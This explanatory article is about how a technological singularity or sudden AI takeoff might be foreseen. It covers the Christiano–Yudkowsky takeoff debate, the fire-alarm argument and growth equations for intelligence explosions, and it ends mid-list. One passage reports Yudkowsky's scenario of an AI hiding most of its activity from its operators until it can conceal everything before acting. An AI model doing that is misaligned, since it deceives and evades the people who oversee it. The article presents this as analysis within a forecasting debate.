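# How a sudden jump in technological progress could be foreseen

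## Three accounts of what would be seen before a sudden jump

A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that forecasts from earlier experience fail. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Most writers on the subject have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, though some mean technology or the economy as a whole. It is unclear what, if anything, people could see before a singularity, and the same problem arises for smaller jumps. Some expect progress to speed up visibly for years, which would serve as a warning. Others think the usual measures would look ordinary until a quantity nobody was watching passed a critical value. Still others expect the rate of progress to switch so abruptly that people could recognise the change only once it was under way.

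### Discontinuities and singularities

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity that brings many years of progress, at the previous rate, at once. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives computer chess as an example. In 2007 the best programs' ratings jumped by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most mental work.) To calculate the size of a jump, AI Impacts (2019) converts the improvement since the last measurement into years at the past rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. A field that stood still for a century and then made up all the lost ground at once would therefore show no discontinuity. Large discontinuities are rare, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*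 (2015) lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress on some measure.

Whether there is a jump depends on what one measures. Boats may get a little better every year, with no break in their range or speed, yet one boat will still be the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts uses this example to show how smooth technical progress could produce an abrupt change in something people care about. The same page notes that a feedback loop, in which each advance makes the next one easier, is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only slightly faster than the one before. If the loop ran fast enough, though, people living through it might not be able to tell it from a discontinuity.

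"Singularity" is harder to define. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

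The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, the models people use to think about the future stop working. This mainly limits predictions about what comes afterwards. Vinge (2010) thought that nobody had learned anything more about the world after the singularity, but that the run-up to it "should be a more tractable question".

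In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, and its value there often goes to infinity. Some models of economic growth reach infinity at a finite date. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counts nine meanings of the term in the literature and notes that few people, if any, find literally infinite progress plausible. In Sandberg's view, a model that reaches infinity can still fit the years before that date, and the infinity is a sign that some change of regime will happen before then. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, also described a singularity as "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

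The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) noticed that the strong forms of these meanings contradict one another, though the weak forms are compatible. He reasoned that if technology follows smooth curves, one can predict fairly precisely when human-level AI will arrive and keep extrapolating past it. But an intelligence explosion would break the curve, since progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The extrapolation also fails if nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do.

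### What each account predicts

The accounts are easiest to tell apart by their doubling times. A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage keeps rising, so the doublings get shorter. World output grew this way for a long time. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post built on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, gives successive doubling times since the year 0 of roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. The doubling time had fallen to about 15 years by 1975 and has since lengthened to 20 or more.

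On the **steepening account**, the headline curve (the measure that most people follow) would look like the earlier part of that series, with doubling times shrinking over several doublings before anything dramatic happened. Better technology would speed up the development of technology, and anyone could see the effects of this feedback loop grow. Lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, would run to years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a testable version, quoted by AI Impacts, in which world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", though doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

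The **hidden-threshold account** predicts that the headline curve will look ordinary until the jump. The jump comes when some other quantity, which has been rising all along, reaches a critical value. Either nobody tracks that quantity or nobody knows the critical value. The headline curve therefore gives no warning, but someone who tracked the other quantity and knew its critical value could see the jump coming long in advance.

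Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each improvement to an intelligent system leads, on average, to some number of further improvements of similar size. If that average is 0.5, one improvement leads to 2 in total, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at 1 or above it has no limit. The average may rise steadily for decades while nearly all the visible change comes in the last few hundredths before 1, so even a threshold this sharp has some precursor, though it comes late.

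Sandberg develops a different case, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which the threshold depends partly on the observer. Human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below it. People are bad at distinguishing levels of ability well below their own, so for a long time the machines seem to make no progress. The machines then pass through the fairly narrow human range and exceed it, which surprises people even though the rate of progress hasn't changed.

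On the **sudden-acceleration account**, the headline curve is steady and then climbs much faster, and the causes show few or no signs of this beforehand. Lead time is close to nothing, so any response must come between the first signs that the rate has changed and the point at which it is too late. Vinge described a "hard takeoff" of this kind, over in perhaps less than 100 hours and "without obvious precursors", and contrasted it with a soft takeoff lasting years. In a later essay that Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge imagined a research group trying variations on its general theory until one experiment works and the world changes within hours.

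The line between a hidden threshold and a sudden acceleration is not always sharp. Vinge compared the precursors of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, but snow piles up before an avalanche, and someone who measured it might know that the slope was dangerous without knowing when it would give way. A threshold can also trigger a change of rate, as in the chain reaction. The difference between the accounts is whether there was a build-up that a better-informed observer could have used to foresee the event. If there was, people were surprised because they were measuring the wrong thing.

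### The same quantity under each account

Take some measure of technological performance that starts at 1 and needs 24 months for its first doubling.

Under the steepening account, the doublings might take 24, 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months and so on, each three quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many such doublings would take a finite time, 24 divided by one quarter, or 96 months. At month 96 the formula gives infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. A real quantity would leave the curve before then, but the date can still be calculated well in advance, because the time left is always three times the length of the doubling just completed. After the third doubling, at month 55.5, 40.5 months remain.

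That warning is weaker than it looks. At month 42, after two doublings, the quantity has reached 4, compared with about 3.4 under steady exponential growth, and a gap of that size is easy to miss in noisy data. The predicted date is also very sensitive to small errors. If the second doubling had taken 19.2 months instead of 18, the ratio would be four fifths and the sum 120 months, so an error of little more than a month moves the predicted singularity by two years. The ratio also may not hold. World output doubled faster and faster for a long time, but then its growth stopped accelerating. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has studied the long-run record, finds that growth rates have been roughly constant since about 1900.

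With a hidden threshold, a quantity might double every 24 months until month 72, then double ten times at once, going from 8 to 8,192. Ten doublings at the old pace would have taken 20 years, so this is a 20-year discontinuity. Someone extrapolating the headline curve could have foreseen the jump no better at month 71 than at month 24. But another measure was rising steadily and stood at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its critical value at months 0, 24, 48 and 72. Someone who watched it and knew the critical value could have predicted the date two years ahead, while someone who believed the critical value was twice as high would have expected nothing before month 168.

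In the sudden-acceleration case, the first three doublings take 24 months each and the next three take 2 months each. The first three are the same as under the hidden threshold, so up to month 72 nobody can tell from the headline curve which of the two is coming. Between months 72 and 78 the quantity rises from 8 to 64, which would have taken six years at the old rate. Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends partly on how often people measure. With readings only at months 72 and 78, the AI Impacts arithmetic gives a jump of five and a half years. With monthly readings, each one is only 11 months ahead of trend. People who measure often would also notice the change sooner. In the first month after the switch the quantity grows by 41%, against 3% in a normal month, which is hard to overlook. Someone who took a reading just before the switch and waited a year for the next would not see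 the change until the quantity was 64 times larger.

### How the accounts combine

These accounts can be combined, and Vinge's 1993 essay draws on all of them. Computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate, so Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he still held to those dates in 2010. The essay also lists symptoms that should grow stronger over the years. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas would catch on faster. Ideas that once took decades to sink into the culture seemed by 1993 to take about eighteen months, though Vinge allowed that his own imagination might just be failing.

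Vinge describes the event itself as much more like a threshold followed by a runaway. The trigger would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", who had only been adjusting some parameters on models that until then had done nothing remarkable. What followed would probably be faster than any technical revolution so far. Vinge expected the idea of a singularity to become commonplace as the event drew nearer, but wrote that "when it finally happens it may still be a great surprise". These expectations are consistent, because a hardware trend may be good enough to predict the event to within a quarter of a century but useless for predicting the month.

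Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes two leaders of AI companies who compare the singularity to a black hole, whose event horizon is the boundary of no return. In February 2025 Elon Musk said humanity was on the event horizon, and that June Sam Altman said it was past the horizon and the takeoff had started. Klainerman, a mathematician, disagrees with both, arguing that current systems can improve parts of their own machinery but have not come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Vinge expected this kind of disagreement if the takeoff was soft. In a 2005 talk he said that both the beginning and the end of a soft takeoff might be open to debate.

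The three accounts require different forecasting methods and could be wrong in different ways. The hidden-threshold account is the hardest to refute, because its defenders can always propose another quantity that nobody measured. It can be tested only if someone names the quantity and its critical value in advance.

| Account | Forecasting method it favours | Finding that would count against it |
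|---|---|---|
| Steepening | Extrapolate the curve and check whether its doubling times are shrinking | A large jump from a curve whose doubling times had held steady |
| Hidden threshold | Find the mechanism and its critical value, then track the quantity that drives it | A named critical value passed with no effect, or a jump with no build-up behind it even in hindsight |
| Sudden acceleration | Set the odds from how often such switches happened in the past, and measure often enough to detect one quickly | Several ever shorter doublings before the jump, or a build-up that let someone date it in advance |

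## Arguments over whether smaller advances would come first

The main argument for the steepening account is that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone builds the thing itself. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a very powerful AI system will come before an incredibly powerful one and have nearly as large an effect. World output might grow by 50% a year with the weaker system and by 100% with the stronger one. Christiano expects the gap between the two to last years, not months.

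The argument that a slightly worse machine would have nearly the same effect depends on investors. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits. AI Impacts makes a similar point with guns. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would work towards that speed even if the first such gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make as an ordinary one. Bullet speed would then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern, since they were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts presents the argument as theory and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

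Gradual progress can still be very fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander was discussing, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Christiano is also not certain that progress will be gradual. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

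### The four-year test

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A companion version uses eight years and two years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, while in 2021 Christiano put actual growth at 3 or 4%. If Christiano is right that the slower doubling will come first, economic statistics will show unheard-of growth for years before the one-year doubling. The test could not be scored until the four years were over, but two years of growth at 15 or 20% would leave little doubt that something had changed.

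If he is wrong, growth could look ordinary until the year in which output doubles. But the test can also fail after plenty of warning. Suppose output grew by 5, 10, 20 and 40% in successive years and then doubled in the fifth. Output would have grown 94% over the first four years, just short of doubling, so this would count as a fast takeoff even though growth had looked extraordinary since the second year.

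AI Impacts checked the general form of the test against history, looking for times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found exceptions only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This mildly supports Christiano, but estimates for those millennia are very rough, and every recorded doubling has taken much longer than four years.

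Yudkowsky expects the test to fail, but in a way that Christiano's description leaves out. In their written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he did not expect growth ever to reach 3,000% a year. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He also thinks output is a poor measure of AI progress, because regulation holds back so much of the economy. People can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. An AI might also hide other precursors on purpose. If it could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators, it would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

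The test is therefore lopsided, as Christiano noticed when he and Yudkowsky were trying to agree on a bet. A four-year doubling would prove Christiano right while people were still around to see it, but Yudkowsky could win only at the end of the world. The test might also never be settled. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of capability has particular significance and that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world. If that is right, the world might never see either doubling.

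### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky accepts that an advance nearly always has precursors, but he denies that their effects are close to as large. His main example is the human brain. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10% of the impact on their environment. Evolution selected early humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet much the same brain could later build nuclear reactors. Natural selection doesn't add many genes at a time, so he argues that a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain must have opened up many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

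Christiano replies that whatever a process optimises tends to improve smoothly, while everything else can change abruptly. Evolution optimised for survival and reproduction, not for making chimps useful, and it is unclear whether humans were much better at surviving and reproducing than earlier hominids. AI developers optimise for usefulness directly, so they should find the useful intermediate designs that evolution missed. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to innovations such as language, which make a group cleverer than its members.

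The reply weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it. It gives a reason evolution might have skipped halfway designs, but this matters only if such designs were possible. Yudkowsky thinks there were none on the route evolution took, because of how the underlying technology of thinking works. He concedes that AI may take a different route. In 2021 he credited GPT-3, an early large language model, with a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", less deep than a chimp's but spread over a huge range of text.

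Evidence from biology could shift the argument a little. AI Impacts would take the comparison between humans and apes more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and if evolution had been selecting for those tasks, even indirectly. AI provides more direct evidence, since developers can build and sell the intermediate designs. Each shallow but broad system that turns out to be valuable supports Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if a small design change suddenly let a system master many fields it had never trained on.

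### Feedback that passes a critical value

Christiano argues by the same reasoning that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky again answers with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same but only the second keeps the reaction going. He grants that a nearly critical pile of uranium preceded the first critical one, but only by an hour.

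The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out time. A factor of 1.001 means growth of 0.1% per generation (one full round of the loop), so a doubling takes about 700 generations. Neutrons go through 700 generations quickly. If each generation were a new AI system that took six months to build, the doubling would take about 350 years. Growth becomes self-sustaining once the factor passes the critical value, but whether anyone would call it an explosion depends on how long each generation takes.

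Christiano similarly objects that if some prototype could go through runaway self-improvement in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have done so first. Human researchers are already improving AI every year. AI would overtake them when it could improve AI about as fast as they do, and Christiano guesses that AI's impact would then be doubling about once a year. The next doublings might take six months and then three. On this view, the speed-up begins at a human pace, which leaves time to notice it.

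Whether smaller advances would come first therefore depends largely on whether AI gradually takes over from human researchers or starts a separate loop of its own. Christiano describes one case in which there would be no warning. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing, he thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely. All the capability would have built up beforehand without affecting the rate of progress, as the hidden-threshold account describes.

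AI Impacts has a more general doubt, because positive feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough and long enough to dominate anything. It would change its mind if quantitative models of the variables in the loop implied very fast growth. Those models need a measure of progress, and Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on one. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of progress would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. Yudkowsky thought this would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

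### The last missing part

A nearly complete system might also be of little use. Yudkowsky argues that an AI built on 19 of the 20 insights it needs will not necessarily have 95% of the ability. In his view, chimps already had perception, memory and a library of concepts, and adding some reflection produced humans. Similarly, an AI program can start working only after its builders learn of a particular training technique. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, contained few new ideas by his count but broke the trend in playing strength.

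Christiano agrees that individual projects make sudden jumps all the time, but he doesn't expect them at the front of a crowded field, where the builders have already made the easy improvements. He thinks computer Go improved quickly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects trillions of dollars to be flowing into AI before it can transform the world, so few important parts would be left untried.

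Yudkowsky doubts that investors would fund the right research. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile cost very little compared with total spending on transport and weapons research at the time, and they came from outside the areas where investors were competing. Similarly, an unusual prototype could appear outside the main areas of investment in a trillion-dollar AI industry.

People can study how closely spending follows the promising designs, at least after the fact. Christiano has said his view would come closer to Yudkowsky's if the field went from $100 billion of research spending in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, because then somebody could leap ahead simply by spending more. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if history showed that simple inventions in general tended to cause discontinuities, and if there were strong reason to think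 intelligence is an especially simple invention.

### What would count before the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano predict nearly the same thing for ordinary years, because both would extrapolate straight lines. Yudkowsky described his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that eventually ends the world smoothly. This similarity makes it hard for either to claim that events have proved him right, though Christiano complained that Yudkowsky was making that claim.

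Christiano thinks he and Yudkowsky ought to disagree more. He argues that if a prototype can come from nowhere and end the world, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come from nowhere too. He expected AI coding assistants to start out poor, improve slightly, and greatly speed up programming well before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky replied that regulation keeps most sudden successes off the market, but said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding tools. Income in those businesses is therefore a fairer test of the two views than world output, and it gives results sooner. Yudkowsky added that growth of 10% in a year, if clearly caused by AI, would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. They also found they disagreed about how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

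### Fire alarms

*Takeoff speeds* assumes that people would respond to the warning from smaller advances. Christiano writes that everyone will probably already be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19, which everybody could see but which still didn't make governments scramble to build more vaccine factories.

Yudkowsky had made the argument at length four years earlier. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group had decided independently, with the same 75% chance of reacting, at least one would have reacted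 in 98% of groups. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky argues that people in a group can fail to react to smoke because nobody wants to look panicky. They try to seem calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that there will be no such signal for AGI before AGI exists.

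That prediction combines a claim about evidence with a claim about agreement. On evidence, Yudkowsky argues that every milestone is ambiguous. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. The first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. If we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that a computer Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have only one. Experts are not much help, since even inventors have misjudged how close their own breakthroughs were. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Most of the panel agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence they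 gave only two tentative answers.

These arguments are reasons to doubt that any single event would tell people how many years are left. Such events can still provide evidence, and AlphaGo did change some of Yudkowsky's estimates. The arguments are also weaker against a series of measurements. Someone who doubts the significance of a Go victory could still check whether doubling times had shortened three times in a row.

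He notes that leading researchers have in effect published their criteria for believing AGI is near. They would have to see how to build it with the tools they have, stop finding their work difficult, or be impressed by how clever their systems seemed in conversation. He thinks these criteria would be met too late to help. He also suggests that readers test themselves by imagining that they gave AGI a 50% chance within some number of years, and that everyone else did too and thought it right to act. If acting then feels much easier, he concludes that uncertainty about the date was not why they hesitated.

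In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, disputes the psychology behind the fire alarm argument. She argues that real fire alarms don't work by creating common knowledge, and that people often ignore them. In one experiment, participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang, often because they assumed that someone would lead them out if it mattered. Grace accepts that people tend to be less cautious about a risk when others are watching, but thinks fear of embarrassment is only part of the reason. She concludes that whether AGI will have a fire alarm is not particularly important. If people can ignore a real alarm, a signal that everyone recognises is not enough to make them act. People may also act without such a signal, as three of the eight groups did in the smoke experiment.

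Later milestones fit Yudkowsky's claim about agreement. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* recounts that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has since managed all of them, and no consensus followed. But this doesn't show that embarrassment prevented agreement. People who dismissed Deep Blue as such a sign were right, because AGI did not arrive in the following decade. False alarms may also do lasting damage. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first and too early, and that others correctly dismiss it but have stopped listening by the time the technology catches up. The page is named after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's AI systems was sentient.

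The two claims would need different studies. To test the claim about evidence, someone has to name an indicator and a lead time in advance, then check them against events. For the claim about agreement, readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking AI researchers what event would be their personal fire alarm and how much warning it would give. An interviewer could return to the same people after that event to find out whether they had changed their forecasts or only their criteria.

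## When a steepening growth curve leads to a singularity in theory

Researchers have been writing equations for self-improving machines since at least 1985. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, built on Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing speed to double at regular intervals. If computers did the research behind that trend, each doubling would halve the time to the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example in which the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

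Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, added a variable for the world's knowledge, W. He assumed that each equal addition to W multiplies computer speed V by the same factor, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = exp(W). Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Human researchers alone would have made computers only 2.7 times faster by t = 1.

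*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), a later version, uses a single equation, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n). If x starts at 1, it reaches infinity at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives t = 10, and 1.01 gives t = 100. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth is exponential and x never reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. Any exponent above 1 produces one, though it may be a long way off.

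### The feedback equation

These early models leave out the fact that research gets harder. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises because the easier ideas have already been used up, so a company has to keep hiring to keep growth steady.

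Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = c A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

The percentage growth rate is now c A^ε. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises as A rises. If ε is negative, it falls, and progress fades even though AI is improving itself. Another way to put the same condition is through the returns ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is positive. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new AI labour to pay for the next. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + ε. Here it always means λ/β.)

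The assumption that E = kA is safest when A measures efficiency, meaning how little computing a given AI system needs to run. If better software makes each system cleverer, using the equation requires estimating how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour still grows in proportion to A in this case, but they call the assumption potentially questionable.

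To find the date at which A reaches infinity, collect the terms in A on one side, which gives dA/A^(1+ε) = c dt. Adding up both sides from the starting level A₀ gives

(A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = c t

If ε is positive, A^(−ε) shrinks to nothing as A grows without limit, which leaves

T∗ = 1/(ε c A₀^ε)

The starting growth rate is c A₀^ε, so T∗ is 1 divided by the product of ε and the starting growth rate. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left until T∗, so it has doubled when half of T∗ has passed and has risen tenfold when nine tenths has passed.

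### A singularity in 19 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is 1.386. Every time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 0.763 times as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training AI. The doublings then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or about 19 months.

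Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, when A has grown about 370-fold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and calculate that it would take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They don't believe the theoretical singularity two months later would occur, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

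Even with these inputs, the date of the singularity depends on what "a doubling in 4.5 months" means. If the first doubling really takes 4.5 months, the singularity arrives after 19.00 months, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies a random version of the model. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the growth rate on the first day, the first doubling takes 3.9 months because the growth rate rises along the way, and the singularity arrives after 16.65 months.

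The 19 months are counted from when AI takes over all the research, not from today. The model assumes that the stock of computers stays fixed once the research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

### How well anyone knows r

The values of λ and β are averages over three fields of AI research: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), the source of these values, uses the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research labour and compares its growth with the field's software progress. For computer vision, it estimates r at 1.26, with a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094. The interval for reinforcement learning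 is wider, from 0.380 to 2.708. For language models, the central estimate is 1.89, with an interval of 1.069 to 3.212, the only one of the three that lies entirely above 1.

The computer vision interval alone includes values that lead to very different outcomes. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 0.727, each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before, and there is no singularity. If r is 2.094, each doubling takes less than half as long as the one before, and the singularity arrives in about eight months.

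The value λ = 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β alone. But T∗ depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ is lowered to 1 and r stays at 1.386, β becomes 0.72 and T∗ rises from 19 months to about 26.

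Paper counts also miss relevant research. Language models use techniques from computer vision, and companies learn from university research that a count of their own staff would leave out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power ("compute") and its staff numbers since late 2022. Compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85. With two thirds of the weight on compute, roughly its share of research spending, inputs grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which puts r just under 1.

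Compute raises a bigger problem, because researchers need it to run experiments. If labour can only partly make up for a fixed supply of compute, Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate of r should be cut to about a third. Even the figure for language models then drops to 0.63. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the extreme cases. If AI researchers can readily replace compute, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If compute and labour are strong complements, so that more of one is little use without more of the other, an explosion needs β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves. The data support either case, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and nobody knows whether they do.

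The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which objects that the simple equation treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, AI must learn new research tasks fast enough, or the tasks that still need people hold up all the rest. It must also become efficient fast enough, or the same computers are only spread over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns on efficiency, the counterpart of r, at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and returns on capability at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

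Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he doesn't regard that figure as the probability of an explosion. The share is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The evidence so far isn't enough to determine whether the feedback equation has a singularity, let alone when it would occur.

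### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord asks a different question, which is how much of the result comes from the form of the equation. In the feedback equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. This is because dA/dt is a power of A. Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from A₀ to infinity is

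T∗ = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, the growth is singular: A reaches infinity at a finite date. Otherwise, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

The function f(A) = A log A falls between the two familiar cases. Growth is super-exponential because the percentage growth rate, log A, keeps rising. But the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite, and the solution is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t, which is finite at every date. The growth rate rises by the same amount with each doubling, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take forever even though each is shorter than the last.

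| dA/dt | How A grows | Time for the nth doubling | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | As the square of time | Gets longer | No |
| A | Exponentially | Stays the same | No |
| A log A | Double exponential | Shrinks roughly as 1/n | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Shrinks roughly as 1/n² | Yes |
| A^1.39 | As a hyperbola | Shrinks by a constant ratio | Yes |

Ord suggests that A log A could describe AI researchers who each contribute a little more as their number grows, because they learn from one another. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But it lies in a narrow gap, and a small change in the returns to research would push growth out of it on either side. The gap becomes much wider once the model allows for the time each improvement takes.

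### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous. In reality, an AI system helps build a successor, which must be trained and put to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If every generation takes six months, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity at a finite date, whatever the returns. For instance, adding A² at each step gives only double exponential growth, while under the matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at a finite date.

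Ord proves exactly when a singularity can occur in a model with separate generations. Write τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on for the successive generation times. There is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + … add up to a finite total;
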